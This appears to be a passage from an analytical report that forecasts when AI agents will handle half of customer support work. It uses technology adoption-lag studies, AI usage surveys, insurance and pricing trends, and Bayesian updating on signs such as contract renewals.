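Economists measure an *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, but a tenth of the lags were 8 years or less and another tenth were 82 years or more. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the work with newer technologies added and found an average of 41 years.

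| Technology | Invented | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Trucks | 1885 | 37 | 38 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner after their invention, but the year a technology was invented is a poor predictor of how long it will take. Electric cars took 37 years, about as long as trucks had, while personal computers, invented in the same year, took 14. The trend can't give exact dates either, because the estimate depends on which technologies are included. The line that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies implies a lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022, while the line they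 fitted to mobile networks alone implies less than two.

These figures show when a technology first arrives in a country, which is the easy part for software that runs in a web browser. Comin and Mestieri separately measured how intensively countries use technologies. They found that countries outside the West used them about half as intensively as Western countries did, and that this gap had widened for newer inventions even as the gap in arrival dates narrowed.

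Generative AI has also gained users quickly while assisting only a small share of work. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, whereas the internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the personal computer after three. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reported that 40 percent of American employees used it at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. But *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated from surveys in late 2024 that it assisted only 1 to 7 percent of working hours. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reported that 62 percent of adults used it by May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about one adult in six, used it every day.

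Generative AI is spreading faster than the computer or the internet did, if we count everyone who has tried it. For forecasting when AI will do half of the work, a closer comparison is AT&T, which opened its first dial exchange in 1919 and needed about two decades to convert half of its network. The worked example allows about six years from the launch of Klarna's assistant until AI handles half of a typical company's support requests. Support software needs no new telephones or buildings, so assuming three or four times AT&T's pace is defensible. A forecaster who expects AI to reach half by the end of 2027, less than four years after Klarna's launch, is assuming about five times AT&T's pace and has to explain why.

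### Signs that should move the forecast

A sign is strong if it is much more likely to appear when adoption is on schedule than when it is not. A forecaster can update a forecast by converting its probability to odds and multiplying the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods. The ratios in the table are rough judgments, and the last column starts from the half-linked chance of 35 percent for the end of 2028.

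| Sign | Condition it bears on | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies renew at full price after a year of use | Reliability, integration | 4 | 68% |
| Sellers charge by result and make a profit | Cost, reliability | 3 | 62% |
| Insurers cut premiums for unsupervised agents | Permission | 3 | 62% |
| A legislature drops a rule requiring a person | Permission | 2 | 52% |
| A company announces a pilot | Reliability | 1.2 | 39% |
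| Executives say they plan to adopt | Integration | 1.1 | 37% |
| Employers report unfilled vacancies | Cost | 1.1 | 37% |

Strong signs often share a cause, so multiplying several ratios together would count the same news more than once.

Some insurers are adding coverage for AI while others are excluding it. The cyber insurer Coalition has added wording that expressly covers a technology business when its AI's errors harm a customer, as Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported on December 2. From January 1, 2027, another insurer, Cowbell, will sell American businesses a separate policy for agents that act on their behalf. The incidents it covers include agents exceeding their authority, such as when someone tricks one into making fraudulent payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). But Lucas (2026),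 in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI. A new policy shows that an insurer thinks it can price the risk, and falling premiums after a year or two of claims would show that it was right.

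Pricing by result matters because it changes who pays for failure. A company that pays for every attempt saves money only if the agent's chance of success, *p*, is above (*a* + *c*)/*W*, as with the freelance projects. A company that pays only for successes saves money if

*p* > *c* / (*W* − *a*)

If an employee's answer costs $4.17 (*W*), an agent's costs $2 (*a*) and checking costs 20 cents (*c*), the threshold falls from 53 percent to 9 percent when the customer pays only for answers that work. The seller then bears most of the risk, and will accept it only if it trusts its product or wants customers badly enough to lose money. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI has begun to offer such terms to some large customers. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a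 2026 survey of companies that build AI products, in which 23 percent priced by result, up from 18 percent six months earlier. It also reports that the support company Intercom first charged $0.99 for a resolution that it expected to cost $1.21. Intercom's chief executive says the product later became about as profitable as ordinary software, but until then the price reflected the company's ambition rather than the product's cost.

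Contract renewals are the best evidence for these forecasts, because a company that renews already knows what the agent costs and what people complain about. Rollouts are weaker evidence. For example, Alibaba gave its agent to all its support workers the day after the trial ended, although ratings had fallen during the trial.

New regulations can also delay the use of AI agents. Gartner expects that regulations guaranteeing access to a person will increase the volume of requests employees handle by 30 percent by 2028. Such regulations would probably be popular, since 84 percent of consumers in a Zendesk survey wanted human help always to be available. A passed law should change a forecast much more than a proposed one.

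Pilot projects are weak evidence of when AI agents will be put to work because the seller chooses the conditions, as Otto did when it sent a self-driving truck of beer down a Colorado highway. Companies' stated plans are little better. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 35 percent of senior executives at leading companies said they had adopted AI agents by 2023, and another 44 percent planned to do so soon. The Census Bureau's figure for all American firms in September 2023 was just under 4 percent. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but an estimate for the whole economy based on the executives' answers would have been about nine times too high.

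A seller's best results need similar care. Eggemeier says that agents resolve 80 to 90 percent of requests at Zendesk's most advanced customers. That is good evidence of what agents can do, but we can't infer much from it about the typical company. Automation rates also depend on which requests a company sends to its staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but it then automates less, so the automation rate and the satisfaction score should be read together.

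### When past delay misleads

Forecasters who have learned from trucks and radiology can make the opposite mistake and treat every past delay as proof of another. That mistake is easy to make in customer support. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020) repeats a Gartner forecast that chatbots would manage 85 percent of customer interactions by 2020. Gartner later forecast one contact in ten by 2026, which shows how far off the earlier forecast was. In 2022, the record supported the conclusion that chatbots would keep disappointing, but less than two years later Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of the company's chats.

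A forecaster who predicts every year that a change won't come in the next year will nearly always look accurate. For useful machine translation, this forecaster would have been right about sixty times in a row after 1954 and then wrong once, in the year when translators most needed the warning. The correct forecasts would not have helped anyone predict when the change would come.

A forecaster can identify the condition that delayed automation in the past and check whether it is still unmet. Chatbots of the 2010s mostly followed scripts, so they failed when customers phrased questions unexpectedly, and few could make changes to an account. Language models have largely solved the wording problem, but many companies still have not given software the power to act on accounts. The old delay is therefore fair evidence about integration but almost none about reliability. Similarly, the safety work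 that delayed the first driverless trucking service will not decide how fast fleets buy the trucks.

The test also needs a date. In the worked example, there is a one-in-four chance that the typical large company will let agents make routine account changes by the end of 2027. If it does, the chance that agents finish half of its requests by the end of 2028 rises from 26 percent to 57 percent, or higher if the conditions are linked. If it does not, the chance falls to about 15 percent. A skeptic who would give the same probability either way is relying on the length of the delay and has no view about its cause.
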